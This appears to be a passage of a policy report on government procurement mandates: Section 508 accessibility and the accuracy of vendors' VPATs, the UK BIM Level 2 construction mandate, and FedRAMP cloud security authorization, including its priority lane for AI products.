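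Universities now use these reports in their own purchasing. According to UW Libraries' *Libraries E-Resource Accessibility Testing*, staff at the University of Washington score a vendor's report before buying or renewing a subscription and negotiate accessibility terms into the contract. The Big Ten Academic Alliance, a group of large US universities, publishes a *Digital Accessibility Vendor Cookbook* that lists the documents suppliers should expect to be asked for. The practice has also spread to Canada, where Section 508 has no legal force. A guide for staff from eCampusOntario, which supports online teaching at Ontario's colleges and universities, notes that most off-the-shelf products have a VPAT online.

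Mainstream software has also become far more accessible since the 1990s. Apple built a screen reader, VoiceOver, into its Mac operating system in 2005, and Microsoft added a tool to Office in 2010 that flags problems such as images without descriptions. Both came after agencies had to start buying accessible technology. But Windows 95 already had settings for people who had trouble using a keyboard or reading the screen, three years before Congress made Section 508 enforceable, so Microsoft clearly had other reasons to care, including its disabled customers. Nobody seems to have compared these companies with similar ones that had no federal business, so how much Section 508 contributed is a guess.

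Section 508 plausibly worked on this kind of product because the federal government is a huge customer. It spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, though that is a small share of national spending. A built-in screen reader also passes the cost test easily, as software features usually do.

Vendors told DeLancey that making their video and audio accessible was prohibitively expensive, and many had no plans to improve. Each film needs its own captions, so the cost rises as a company publishes more. Vendors also often argued that they couldn't be responsible for material from other publishers.

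In 2005 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for accessibility requirements that public buyers could use, and in 2014 they published EN 301 549, which covers much the same technology as Section 508 and also relies on WCAG. ITI's template now has separate editions for Section 508, WCAG and the European standard, plus one that combines all three, so a vendor can answer American and European buyers in a single document. That makes it cheaper to sell one accessible product in both markets. This is still mostly evidence about governments, since EN 301 549 began as a standard for public purchasing.

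### How agencies score on their own rule

The federal government has had a quarter of a century to apply Section 508 to itself. The U.S. Access Board's announcement of GSA's latest assessment, *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026), acknowledged that the government was still falling short of its legal obligations.

GSA gave agencies an average of 1.96 out of 5 for how well their technology conforms to the standards. Only 37 percent of their most-viewed public web pages and 45 percent of their most-viewed public videos conformed fully. The figure for web pages was 23 percent the year before, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA’s latest Section 508 assessment*. GSA warns against reading this as progress, because fewer agencies responded and the reporting rules had changed. Another 43 agencies didn't respond.

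These figures are a poor test of vendors, since agencies write many of those pages and documents themselves. The software figures are a better test. Agencies reported owning about 47,000 pieces of software and had tested 5 percent of them in the past year, of which 47 percent conformed fully. So agencies had recently confirmed full conformance for only about 2 percent of their software. The conformance rate of the software they did not test that year is unknown.

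GSA also scored how thoroughly agencies build accessibility into their purchasing, and the average was fairly good, at 3.44. Agencies with better purchasing scores didn't have noticeably more accessible technology, but agencies that tested their technology and fixed the faults did. All of this is self-reported, and agencies that test widely tend to find more problems than those that test a few hand-picked items, which makes agencies hard to compare. Still, the pattern fits the table above, where agencies ask for accessibility more often than they check that they got it. The Energy Star reviews measured only whether agencies asked, and Section 508 shows that asking can mean little when the buyer can't easily see the result.

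### How accurate vendors' reports are

Buyers elsewhere rely on the same VPATs, so errors in them spread too. DeLancey ran an automated accessibility scan on three pages from each of the 17 vendors' platforms, compared the results with their VPATs, and found at least one discrepancy for 16 vendors. Of the 189 answers the scan could check, 37 (19.6 percent) were wrong, meaning that the vendor had claimed full compliance or marked the item "not applicable" but the scan found a fault. Three-quarters of vendors claimed full compliance for on-screen forms, such as search boxes, but every platform had at least one problem with these forms.

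The true error rate was probably higher, because DeLancey left out the 83 answers that needed a person to check. For *Filling the Gap in Database Usability* (Willis and O'Reilly, 2020), two librarians at Wichita State University tested databases by hand. According to Tucker and colleagues, they found that only 10 percent of VPATs fully matched the test results, while 61 percent matched in part. Common faults included images without descriptions and places where keyboard users get stuck.

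These studies cover library databases, which aren't typical of software. A company such as Microsoft has specialist staff and large customers who complain, so its reports may well be better. But GSA found that agencies also considered vendors' reports "inconsistent or unreliable" and had to spend time checking the claims themselves.

Not all of the errors are dishonest. One vendor told DeLancey that its pages met a rule about skipping repeated menus because users could bookmark the pages, which suggests that whoever filled in the form didn't understand the question. One of the four academic librarians Tucker and colleagues interviewed, who had more than a decade in the field, had seen the reports become more accurate but still wouldn't take them at face value. Energy Star moved to outside testing after GAO embarrassed the program with fake products, but the VPAT has never had an equivalent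 scandal and still depends on the vendor's word.

### Errors on the million most popular sites

The nonprofit WebAIM scans the home pages of the million most popular websites every year for failures of the WCAG criteria. In 2025, it found detectable failures on 94.8 percent of the pages, with an average of 51 errors per page (WebAIM, 2025). WebAIM's 2026 report put the average at 56.1. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that the share of pages with failures rose to 95.9 percent in 2026, still below the 97.8 percent found in 2019. Ott thinks the latest rise may be ordinary variation. Either way, the share has fallen by only about two percentage points in seven years, and the real failure rate is higher because automated scans miss many faults.

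Section 508 can't fairly be blamed for all of this, because a clothes shop doesn't sell its website to the government, so a federal purchasing mandate gives it no reason to change. If the mandate had changed the tools that web developers use, some of the benefit should still have reached the shop, but there's little sign of that. Home pages built with WordPress, the most common publishing system in the 2025 scan, averaged 50 errors, almost exactly the overall figure. Even with an accessible publishing system, a shop can choose pale gray text on a white background, just as customers could leave Energy Star's sleep feature unused.

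In the 2025 scan, pages with .gov addresses averaged 19.6 errors and .edu pages averaged 23.6, compared with 49.8 for .com pages. This is encouraging, because sites whose owners had a legal duty to be accessible did much better than those whose owners mostly had none. But government sites may simply be plainer, with fewer advertisements, and many .gov addresses belong to states and cities that Section 508 doesn't bind.

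### What other laws contributed

Most of those .edu sites must be accessible because of other laws. Universities have to accommodate disabled students under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) or another part of the Rehabilitation Act, and in 2010 the Justice and Education Departments warned college presidents against requiring students to use e-readers that blind people couldn't operate. Universities that demand a VPAT are therefore using a federal purchasing form, in large part to reduce their risk of a discrimination case under those laws.

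Private companies also face lawsuits. In 2008, Target agreed to pay $6 million to settle a case brought by blind customers over its website, and plaintiffs now file thousands of web accessibility suits a year. Judges disagree about how far the ADA covers websites, and Nakata (2026), in *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, found that the outcome of recent cases depended on where the plaintiff filed. Even so, these suits are a far greater risk than Section 508 to a retailer with no federal contracts.

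A separate Justice Department rule, issued in April 2024, requires state and local governments to make their websites and mobile apps meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA, including content that vendors supply. Governments serving 50,000 people or more originally had until April 24, 2026. Four days before that deadline, the department extended it to April 26, 2027 (*Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability*, 2026). Smaller governments have until April 26, 2028. Nordqvist's *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (2026) reported the same dates in late November. The dates could still change because the department has said it will look for ways to cut the cost of compliance, according to the National Association of Counties' *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026).

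The rush before the original deadline is evidence against Tillipman's claim. If Section 508 had made accessibility normal across the software market, public universities could have bought compliant products without much trouble. Instead, the librarians that Tucker and colleagues interviewed said many vendors seemed unaware of the new rule or unready for it. One librarian, who was trying to assess about 100 suppliers in a hurry, said that accessibility had "kind of eaten my job." Four librarians are a small sample, and some of these vendors probably sell little to federal agencies, but spillover from Section 508 would have had to reach such vendors to make accessibility normal across the market.

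The European Union has gone beyond purchasing rules. Since June 28, 2025, the European Accessibility Act has applied directly to private companies that sell certain products and services to consumers, including computers, smartphones, e-books, banking and online shopping. Companies that break it face penalties under national law. It is too early to measure the effect. *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), from the web development firm Agiledrop, cites WebAIM's latest figures, but WebAIM scanned sites worldwide and did so only eight months after the act took effect.

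The librarians noticed that vendors that sell in Europe seemed to know more about accessibility, while small scholarly societies, which sell mainly to their own members, often seemed unaware of the requirements. The vendors that sell in Europe may simply be bigger, but a society that sells almost nothing to the US government had little reason to learn what Section 508 requires.

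## Building information modelling in British public construction

The British government gave its construction suppliers almost five years, from May 2011 to April 2016, to learn building information modelling (BIM), while the US government gave its agencies 180 days to start buying Energy Star computers. The suppliers needed the time because in 2011 nobody had written most of the standards they would have to meet.

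### Shared models instead of separate drawings

On a traditional project, the architect, the structural engineer and the heating contractor each make their own drawings. If a duct runs through a beam, the builders may not find out until they are on site, when moving either one is expensive. With BIM, each firm makes a three-dimensional digital model, and software can overlay the models to find the clash before construction starts. The models also hold structured data, such as a boiler's manufacturer, part number and service dates, which the owner can use long after construction ends.

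*An Overview of the Feasibility of Achieving Level 2 Building Information Modeling* (Ganah and John, 2015) describes the four levels of BIM in British policy. At Level 0, firms work with 2D computer drawings, and at Level 1 they add some 3D. At Level 2, which the government chose for its mandate, every firm on the project produces 3D models and shares them under common rules. At Level 3, everyone works in a single online model.

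Level 2 also covered how firms handled information. The client had to state in its tender documents what data it wanted and when, and the suppliers had to divide up the work of producing it and exchange files in a set way. The standard format for giving the client data was COBie, a spreadsheet layout that US public agencies had developed. Stephen Hamil, a director at NBS, which sells technical specifications to the construction industry, insisted that Level 2 meant this whole process and not just a 3D model.

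### Writing the standards before the deadline

The government had a lot of buying power. The Cabinet Office's *Government Construction Strategy* (2011) put the public sector at about 40 percent of a £110 billion industry, though a government paper the next year put it at 30 percent. The mandate covered a smaller share than either estimate because it applied only to projects that central departments bought. Local authorities handled most public housing work. Without housing, the public share falls to about a quarter of the industry, and some of that was also local authority work.

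The plan came from the BIM Industry Working Group, a group of construction firms, clients and software suppliers. Its *Building Information Modelling (BIM) Working Party Strategy Paper* (March 2011) recommended a "push" that gave suppliers standards, guides and training, and a "pull" in which government clients all asked for the same data. An earlier industry report had suggested a mandate only for central projects above £50 million, but the group thought the evidence supported a much wider one. It proposed small steps over five years and set the target with the slowest firms in mind, since the leading ones were already investing. It expected the program to cost about £4 million.

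The group also warned government clients to be very specific, because suppliers "will only provide that which is asked for." It told them to actively use the data they received.

The Cabinet Office accepted the five-year plan in May 2011, as part of a drive to cut the cost of public construction by 15 to 20 percent. It blamed the slow spread of BIM on incompatible systems, missing standards and clients who each wanted something different. A government and industry team, the BIM Task Group, then worked with Britain's standards body and trade organizations to fill the gaps. Fenwick Elliott's *BIM*, a briefing from a construction law firm, lists the seven parts of Level 2:

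| Date | Document | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2012 (announced) | Government Soft Landings | Makes designers plan for how a building will run after handover |
| 2013 | PAS 1192-2 | Rules for managing information during design and construction |
| March 2013 | CIC BIM Protocol | Contract addendum that sets out each firm's BIM duties |
| March 2014 | PAS 1192-3 | Rules for managing information once the building is in use |
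| September 2014 | BS 1192-4 | British rules for COBie data |
| April 2015 | BIM Toolkit | Helps clients write their requirements and assign tasks |
| May 2015 | PAS 1192-5 | Rules for keeping sensitive building data secure |

Suppliers therefore had about three years with the main specification, not five, which is still generous. Clients had less time, because the toolkit for writing their requirements arrived only a year before the deadline, and half of it was still a public test version in autumn 2015.

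Many suppliers weren't ready either. In October 2015 the Electrical Contractors' Association reported that only 16 percent of building services firms felt fully ready to use BIM. Ganah and John, who reviewed the published research that year, judged the target achievable for large firms but not for small and medium ones. When the rule began on April 4, 2016, only one in ten respondents to the NBS (2016) survey thought the industry could deliver on it. The Task Group, however, announced in a statement on Bdaily, *April 4 Mandate an ‘Internationally Unparalleled Achievement’* (2016), that every central department had reached the milestone and now required bidders to demonstrate Level 2.

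### How many firms use BIM

NBS has surveyed the industry since 2011, and most claims about BIM adoption in Britain come from its figures.

| Survey | Share of respondents using BIM |
| --- | --- |
| 2011 | 13% |
| 2015 | 48% |
| 2016 (mandate begins) | 54% |
| 2017 | 62% |
| 2018 | nearly 75% |
| 2020 | 73% |
| 2021 | about 70% |
| 2023 | 70% |
| 2025 | about 70% |

Adoption of building information modelling grew more than fivefold in seven years, but NBS (2019) reported no increase that year, and adoption has hardly changed since.

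These numbers are probably too high for the industry as a whole. People choose whether to answer, and those who use BIM have more reason to. Each survey from 2017 to 2023 had between about 700 and 1,100 responses, in an industry of more than 300,000 businesses. According to Designing Buildings' *Digital Construction Report NBS*, written by NBS's research manager, 28 percent of the 723 respondents in 2023 worked outside the UK, two-thirds were consultants and 17 percent were BIM specialists. More than 90 percent of those specialists used BIM, and leaving them out lowers the 2023 figure from 70 percent to about 65. NBS also sells BIM products, so it benefits if firms think everyone else is adopting BIM.

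The surveys also count people as BIM users when they do much less than Level 2 requires. In 2023, about a quarter of respondents thought of BIM simply as working with 3D models. Only 36 percent exchanged information in COBie, even though it had been part of Level 2 since 2014.

### Large firms and small ones

The gap in BIM use between large and small firms is too wide for sampling problems to explain. Malleson, who ran the NBS research, found in *One size fits all* (2016) that architects' practices with more than 50 people were more than twice as likely to use BIM as those with five or fewer. Five years later, 99 percent of the larger practices and 57 percent of the smaller ones used it, according to Construction Management's *BIM now the norm among major architectural practices*. Among construction firms of all kinds, the figures were 77 and 55 percent.

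BIM has a large fixed cost, mainly software, training and the work a firm loses while its staff learn it. A large firm can spread that cost over many projects, but a small firm that mostly designs house extensions can't, and its clients rarely ask for a model. In NBS's *A Digital Evolution Majority Using BIM* (2020), 64 percent of those who hadn't adopted BIM blamed a lack of client demand, 56 percent a lack of expertise and 46 percent the cost. An architect at a medium-sized practice said in the 2021 survey, "Until we are asked consistently for BIM data, we will not fully adopt."

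Small firms could profit from BIM if they used it often. David Miller, who ran a small architecture practice, reported in the UK government's *Building Information Modelling* (2012) that costs rose in line with income while the firm was learning, then leveled off as fees kept growing. The government chose the example to promote BIM, so it may not be typical, but it is consistent with the 2020 survey, in which 69 percent of BIM users applied it to most or all of their projects. Once a firm has paid to learn BIM, keeping a second way of working for private clients is a nuisance, and software companies prefer to sell one version of a product for the same reason.

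### Clients who didn't know what to ask for

Government clients had to write their requirements and do much of the checking themselves, judging whether bidders could meet the requirements and inspecting the data at the end. Private bodies such as BRE Global and BSI already certified firms for Level 2 when the rule began, but there was no scheme under the UK's national accreditation service. Hamil reported later in 2016 that the service was to set one up. The Cabinet Office's strategy named no penalty for a department that bought a building without asking for BIM.

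A year into the mandate, 51 percent of more than 1,000 respondents to an NBS survey said the government wasn't enforcing it, and only 9 percent thought it was living up to its promise, according to Building's *NBS survey shows most respondents believe central government failing to follow through* (2017). The share who said the government wasn't enforcing the mandate rose to 62 percent in 2018. Most respondents that year knew about the rule, with 63 percent agreeing that the government required BIM on its projects, according to Construction Management's *NBS report reveals positive feedback on BIM take-up*.

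This finding reflects what suppliers believed, not a count of contracts. Some respondents may never have worked for a central department, and others may have blamed the government for what local councils did, though the mandate didn't cover councils. Malleson reported in *Two-thirds of practices are now using BIM* that many respondents complained about local government. Architects were also less critical than other respondents, with 43 percent saying the rule wasn't enforced. No audit like the Alliance to Save Energy's review of US solicitations seems to exist for the British mandate, so the compliance rate is unknown.

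Even so, the complaints fit other evidence about the clients. In NBS's *A third of the industry is still not clear* (2017), 72 percent of respondents said that clients didn't understand the benefits of BIM. The Task Group had concentrated its help on six departments and agencies, including Highways England and the Ministry of Justice, and had aimed only to bring them to "awareness and readiness" by the deadline. A client who doesn't know which data will help run a hospital can't write a useful requirement, and a supplier who gets a vague one has little reason to do more than draw in 3D. According to the European Commission's Public Buyers Community, a survey of BIM in European public purchasing also identified a lack of training for buyers as a barrier.

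The 2011 working group had warned about this. The government followed the group's advice on suppliers fairly closely but its advice on clients much less so. Section 508 had a similar weakness, since US agencies often failed to test the software they bought. But those agencies could at least copy the accessibility standards into a contract, whereas a BIM client had to work out its own needs for each building.

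### The savings the government claimed

The government estimated in 2012 that BIM could save the construction industry and its clients £2 billion a year. The figure came from an internal 2008 study, done before anyone had proposed the mandate.

Figures from individual projects were smaller and more concrete. The Ministry of Justice credited BIM with saving nearly £1 million on a £20 million young offenders' institution at Cookham Wood in Kent. It reported this before construction started, so it must have been comparing the cost with an estimate of what the building would otherwise have cost. The Environment Agency reported saving about £600,000 a year on moving data from construction projects to the teams that run the finished assets. Highways England reported a "potential" saving of about £1 million. All three organizations were promoting the program.

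The biggest claim comes from the Centre for Digital Built Britain, a Cambridge body that took over much of the Task Group's work. Its *PwC BIM Benefits Methodology and Report* states that BIM had "supported" £3 billion of savings on government construction, as measured by the Cabinet Office in March 2016. The Cabinet Office used benchmarking, which compares the cost of new projects with the cost of similar earlier ones. This method can't separate the effect of BIM from that of other reforms of the time, so the £3 billion is poor evidence about BIM. The 2011 strategy itself pointed out that departments could save a substantial amount almost at once by holding every project to the lower end of past costs, which doesn't require a model of any kind.

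PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, developed a better method for the government. It lists the possible benefits of BIM at each stage of a project and measures them separately, so that analysts can trace a saving to a particular use of the model. However, the BIM program directed the work, and PwC applied the method to projects that had used BIM without comparing them to a matching group that hadn't. About half of the users in the 2020 survey said BIM had made them more profitable, and in 2017 only 4 percent wished they hadn't adopted it, but firms that tried BIM and gave up may not have answered.

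### What replaced Level 2

The British standards became the basis for an international one, ISO 19650, whose first parts were available from the start of 2019. The levels then fell out of official use. The UK BIM Framework, a collection of standards and guidance, now explains how to apply ISO 19650 in Britain and how to move from the older documents. In 2021 the government's Infrastructure and Projects Authority restated the purchasing rule as an "information management mandate," which emphasises the data departments need rather than the modelling.

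Suppliers have been slow to move to ISO 19650. In 2021, a third of respondents still worked to the old Level 2 documents, and only 14 percent of smaller practices used ISO 19650, compared with 33 percent of larger ones. NBS's *BIM comes of age in construction* (2025) reported that almost one in three professionals thought of BIM as following ISO 19650, up from one in five in 2023. The rise may be smaller, because NBS's research manager had earlier given the 2023 figure as 27 percent. The share who described BIM as just 3D models with data fell from a quarter to 15 percent.

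The standards have outlasted the organizations behind the mandate. The Centre for Digital Built Britain, which closed in September 2022, had counted 35 attempts in 70 years to make British construction more efficient. It had warned that the industry goes back to its old habits if the central push ends too early. BIM use hasn't fallen since the Centre closed, so the warning looks too pessimistic in this respect.

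### Whether the mandate caused the spread

BIM use rose from 13 to 48 percent before the rule took effect. The software may have been spreading anyway, or firms may equally have been preparing for a deadline they had known about since 2011. NBS ran its first survey in the year the rule was announced, so there is no earlier trend to help distinguish the two explanations. Some growth would have happened regardless, because the Cabinet Office noted in 2011 that leading firms could already work in a fully shared 3D environment.

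Private clients also drove BIM adoption. Hamil told *Building* ("But worries grow government is not enforcing 2016's BIM Level 2 mandate") that some large ones were ahead of the public sector, especially hotel and supermarket chains that repeatedly put up similar buildings. According to NBS, respondents used BIM on 77 percent of private projects and 62 percent of public ones by 2020. If the government had been the main source of demand, BIM use should have been higher on public projects.

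The mandate also affected private demand for BIM. From 2012 the government worked with private clients so that they would ask for BIM in the same way as public ones. Once free standards, contract terms and trained staff existed, a supermarket could use them without paying to develop its own. Much the same happened with green buildings in California, where private developers hired people who had trained for public work. The contractor Kier reported that demand for Level 2 projects from public and private clients combined rose 90 percent over the 18 months to May 2017, but this is one company's figure and doesn't show which group asked first.

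Canada is a useful comparison because it had no national BIM mandate. NBS also surveyed other countries around 2016, and about two-thirds of its Canadian respondents used BIM, against 48 percent in Britain. The samples may not be comparable. The *2nd Annual BIM Report 2019* comes from a separate Canadian survey, started because the country had no consistent benchmark. The first round of that survey covered only the Toronto area and received just over 250 responses. Still, the Canadian figure makes it hard to argue that Britain needed a mandate to get most designers using BIM.

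The mandate probably affected how British firms used BIM more than whether they used it. Software vendors had good reason to sell 3D modelling tools without government help, but no single vendor or client was likely to write common rules for the whole industry and give them away. The government paid for that work, and its promise to buy gave firms a reason to take part. Government departments then used the rules less than some private companies did.

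## Cloud security authorization under FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets US agencies share security reviews of cloud services, which run on the vendor's servers and reach users over the internet. One agency reviews a service, and the others reuse the evidence. A British department buying a building, by contrast, had to check the supplier's BIM work itself.

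The federal government is a fairly small customer in the cloud market. Amazon's cloud business alone sold more in 2024 than the government spends in a year on all its information technology.

### One service, step by step

Suppose an agency wants to use a company's online software for managing case files. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the traditional route to FedRAMP authorization.

FedRAMP first classifies a cloud service by how much harm a security failure could do: limited (low impact), serious (moderate), or severe or catastrophic (high). Each level has a baseline, a list of security controls from a catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. The controls cover matters such as who can log in and how the vendor encrypts data. About three-quarters of the authorizations that agencies held in April 2023 were at the moderate level.

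The company then writes a security plan that explains how it meets each control. It chooses and pays a third-party assessment organization, an accredited firm that tests the controls and reports the results. The company must also list the weaknesses the assessor found and plan how to fix them.

Next, the agency that wants the software, known as the sponsor, reads the whole package and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. If it can, it issues an authorization to operate. FedRAMP's office at GSA also reviews the package and then lists the service in a public marketplace. Until 2024, a vendor could instead apply to a board of chief information officers from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA, which reviewed a small number of services that it selected.

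A second agency that wants the software doesn't have to repeat the testing. It reads the same package, but it must still issue its own authorization because the law makes each agency responsible for its own risk. FedRAMP complained in a March 2026 notice that many people still mistake its approval for permission to use a service anywhere in government.

Monitoring continues for as long as agencies use the service. Under the traditional rules the vendor scans for vulnerabilities every month, an assessor retests the core controls every year, and the vendor asks permission before making a significant change.

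FedRAMP can revoke a service's approval and remove it from the marketplace, a harsher penalty than any vendors faced under Section 508. In July 2026 it sent an emergency test message to the providers of all 662 approved services, and the providers of 652 answered. It publicly named the other ten services, which included products from Accenture's federal arm and the security company Forcepoint, and gave their providers two weeks to submit a plan or lose approval.

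### From a memo to a statute

The White House budget office created FedRAMP in a memo of December 8, 2011, a year after it told agencies to move to the cloud where feasible. The program opened in June 2012, and agencies had two years to bring the cloud services they already used into compliance. The memo bound only agencies, but FedRAMP compliance soon became a practical requirement for any vendor that wanted to sell them cloud services. Tillipman sees this as the usual path of a federal risk framework, which starts as policy and becomes a condition of doing business.

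Congress put FedRAMP into law in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill. The FedRAMP Authorization Act replaced the program's old board with a new one and required GSA to automate security reviews. The statute made the program harder to abolish but left its details open to change. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget rescinded the original goals and structure and told FedRAMP to start again on a different plan.

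FedRAMP approved services slowly at first. GAO counted 300 in April 2023, and FedRAMP (2025) put the total at a little over 350 after 13 years, or about 27 a year. The program then approved 144 in fiscal 2025. The July 2026 test included 662 services, which implies roughly 170 more in the ten months after that fiscal year.

Reuse of authorizations grew too. The 24 largest agencies held 390 authorizations in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. With 300 services available in April 2023, that averages about five agencies per service, so agencies did share authorizations. They did so unevenly, with six agencies holding 100 or more each and 13 holding fewer than 50.

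### Agencies that used unauthorized services

Many agencies also bought services without FedRAMP authorization. GAO surveyed the same 24 agencies for *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), and 15 said they didn't always use FedRAMP. One of them used 90 unauthorized services, and the other 14 used a total of 157. Of 47 cloud providers that answered a separate survey, 31 said agencies had used their unauthorized services during fiscal 2017.

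GAO sent out the agency survey in June 2018, when there were between 390 and 926 authorizations. As a rough estimate, the 247 unauthorized services were therefore perhaps a fifth to two-fifths of what these agencies were using. Agencies had a reason to underreport unauthorized services.

By early fiscal 2023, nine agencies had told the budget office that they used cloud services without FedRAMP authorization, and 14 had said they used none. One of the nine was GSA, which runs FedRAMP. The count may be too low, because the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs weren't among the nine but told GAO that they had used such services. They said some of the services met needs particular to the agency and others predated FedRAMP.

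GAO blamed the budget office, which required agencies to use FedRAMP but didn't properly monitor whether they did. GAO recommended better monitoring in 2019, but the office still hadn't fully acted on the recommendation in January 2024. As with Energy Star, agencies that ignored the rule faced almost no penalty.

Agencies can also choose a vendor before it has FedRAMP approval. In July 2026, Veterans Affairs clarified that a vendor doesn't need certification to win a cloud contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This helps newcomers, although the agency still has to authorize the service before using it.

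### What an authorization costs

Nobody knows what a FedRAMP authorization typically costs, because neither agencies nor vendors kept consistent records. GAO asked six agencies what they had spent on sponsoring services between 2020 and 2022. The Labor Department had no figures, and the other five gave estimates for 59 services.

| Agency | Services with an estimate | Estimated cost to the agency per service |
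| --- | --- | --- |
| Small Business Administration | 2 | $18,000 on average |
| Health and Human Services | 18 | $69,000 on average for 16, $16,000 for the other 2 |
| Homeland Security | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 |
| Veterans Affairs | 27 | $380,000 on average |
| Treasury | 5 | $205,000 to $706,000 |

Much of the twentyfold gap in reported costs between Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration probably comes from differences in accounting, though Veterans Affairs may also do far more thorough reviews. Some agencies multiplied an average number of hours by a labor rate. Others included the cost of authorizing their own systems that used the service, and Homeland Security added yearly reassessments.

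The vendors' figures are no better, because companies counted different things. Eight of the 13 companies GAO selected reported costs, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.5 million. One company reported $367,000 for its assessor alone, while a small business reported $3 million for staff, contractors, the assessor and infrastructure changes. The $3 million figure is closer to what a newcomer should expect, since the $367,000 leaves out most of the work.

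Vendors also faced long waits. In late 2024 nearly 90 services were in the queue for FedRAMP's final review, and the office planned to finish 50 that year. Final authorization was taking more than a year and sometimes almost two. A vendor starting from nothing could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it could find a sponsor.

### Why vendors built separate government clouds

Nearly every service that FedRAMP approved in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a government-focused product, not the one the vendor sold to businesses. FedRAMP now says its requirements "effectively forced" vendors to build these separate versions, which it describes as worse and more expensive than the commercial ones.

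One cause was the technical detail of the controls. NIST's catalogue leaves blanks for each organization to fill in, such as how often to run a check. FedRAMP filled in most of them for everyone, generally using values that the Defense and Homeland Security departments had agreed on before they adopted any commercial cloud services. Vendors had often built their products for commercial customers and had to rework them to comply. Two companies told GAO that they had to change their encryption to meet a federal standard. Four said they had to perform functions such as vulnerability management twice, once for commercial customers and once for the government.

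The rule on significant changes probably did more damage. Commercial cloud companies update their products constantly, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said in 2023 that FedRAMP took 4 to 12 months to review a significant change. A vendor that ran one version for everyone would have had to hold back new features from its private customers while it waited for an agency's approval. Running a second version for the government was cheaper for any vendor with a sizeable commercial business.

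Private customers gained little from the extra security the government had asked for, because most of it went into a product that only the government used. A bank that bought the commercial version got a product that no FedRAMP assessor had examined.

### What reached other customers

In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Schoemaker (2024) is more optimistic about federal cybersecurity rules in general. Schoemaker argues that companies often extend practices developed for government contracts to their commercial business, and that NIST's framework has become a de facto standard worldwide. Extending practices this way is plausible when they don't depend on a particular product, such as staff training or breach planning. But Schoemaker doesn't measure the effect, and the separate government clouds show that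 it had limits.

FedRAMP's clearest spillover was to other governments. GovRAMP, formerly StateRAMP, is a nonprofit that verifies cloud services for state and local governments and public education. It uses the same NIST catalogue as FedRAMP, so a vendor's work for one program carries over to the other, according to *GovRAMP vs FedRAMP*, a guide from the consultancy Elevate Consult. Vendors can therefore spread the cost of a government version over more public buyers, which makes it easier to keep that version separate from the commercial one.

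After years of pushing vendors to build something other than their commercial products, FedRAMP is now trying to get the government to buy those products. Many companies already pay for a SOC 2 Type II audit, a security report that business customers commonly request. Since 2026 FedRAMP has accepted this audit as a basis for an entry-level approval, which agencies can use for low-risk trials. It admits that the quality of these audits is a concern and requires a proper assessment before long-term use. It has also stopped filling in most of the blanks in NIST's catalogue, so a vendor can record what its commercial service already does.

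### Small vendors and the search for a sponsor

Like BIM, FedRAMP has a large fixed cost that burdens small firms most. A startup also has to pay this cost before knowing whether any agency will buy its product.

The sponsor rule made this worse because the first agency does the expensive review and later ones reuse it, so every agency has a reason to wait for another to go first. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used. Four of the vendors GAO questioned, two of them small businesses, had trouble finding a sponsor. Some agencies told vendors that they wanted the product but did not want to sponsor it.

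This arrangement favored companies that already had approval. They could use their existing authorization package to sell to a second agency, while a rival with a better product was still looking for its first sponsor. GAO warned that these difficulties could deter vendors, including small ones, from applying. Their effect on competition and prices is unknown, because no one seems to have compared what agencies paid for authorized services with what private customers paid for similar ones.

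One way for small vendors to get around the problem is to work with a company that specializes in FedRAMP authorization. Vannevar, which makes AI software for homeland security, got approval at the high level through a partnership with Knox Systems (Edwards, 2026, *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization for AI-Driven Tech*). In 2026 FedRAMP also began to review a limited number of traditional applications itself, without a sponsor, but only for companies that had already invested in the process. Services at the high level still need a sponsor on the traditional route.

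### The faster route and its lane for AI

GSA announced a new route, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. FedRAMP reviews the service directly, so the vendor doesn't need a sponsor. The vendor replaces long written descriptions with evidence that it meets a set of "key security indicators," preferably from repeatable automated checks. An outside assessor still validates the results.

Twenty-six companies entered the first pilot in the summer of 2025, which FedRAMP (2025) said was more than the old board had processed in its last four years. The office could review only 13 of them in that phase, partly because the government shut down that autumn. It was also short-staffed. Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported that FedRAMP's budget had fallen from $22 million to $11 million and that it had 28 employees left after losing about 50.

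In August 2025 FedRAMP gave some AI services priority. To qualify, a product had to be an enterprise version with demand inside government, be available through GSA's main purchasing schedule, and be able to meet the 20x pilot requirements within two months (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the priority list in September. The second 20x pilot, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026, was open only to AI products on the priority list, a few kinds of security tool, and companies that had passed the first pilot (FedRAMP, 2026).

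FedRAMP's priority lane moved AI companies up the queue but didn't add a test of what their models can do. FedRAMP examines how well a service protects federal data, so a service could pass just as easily if its model could help someone build a weapon.

The 20x route opened to everyone in June 2026, with new rules and level names. Class A is the entry-level approval for trials, and Classes B, C and D correspond roughly to low, moderate and high. In early November, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to earn a Class C under the full rules. ChatGPT and more than a dozen other products had pilot Class C certifications, and Google's Gemini for Government had a pilot certification at Class B. Companies including Anthropic had begun the process for nearly 100 products.

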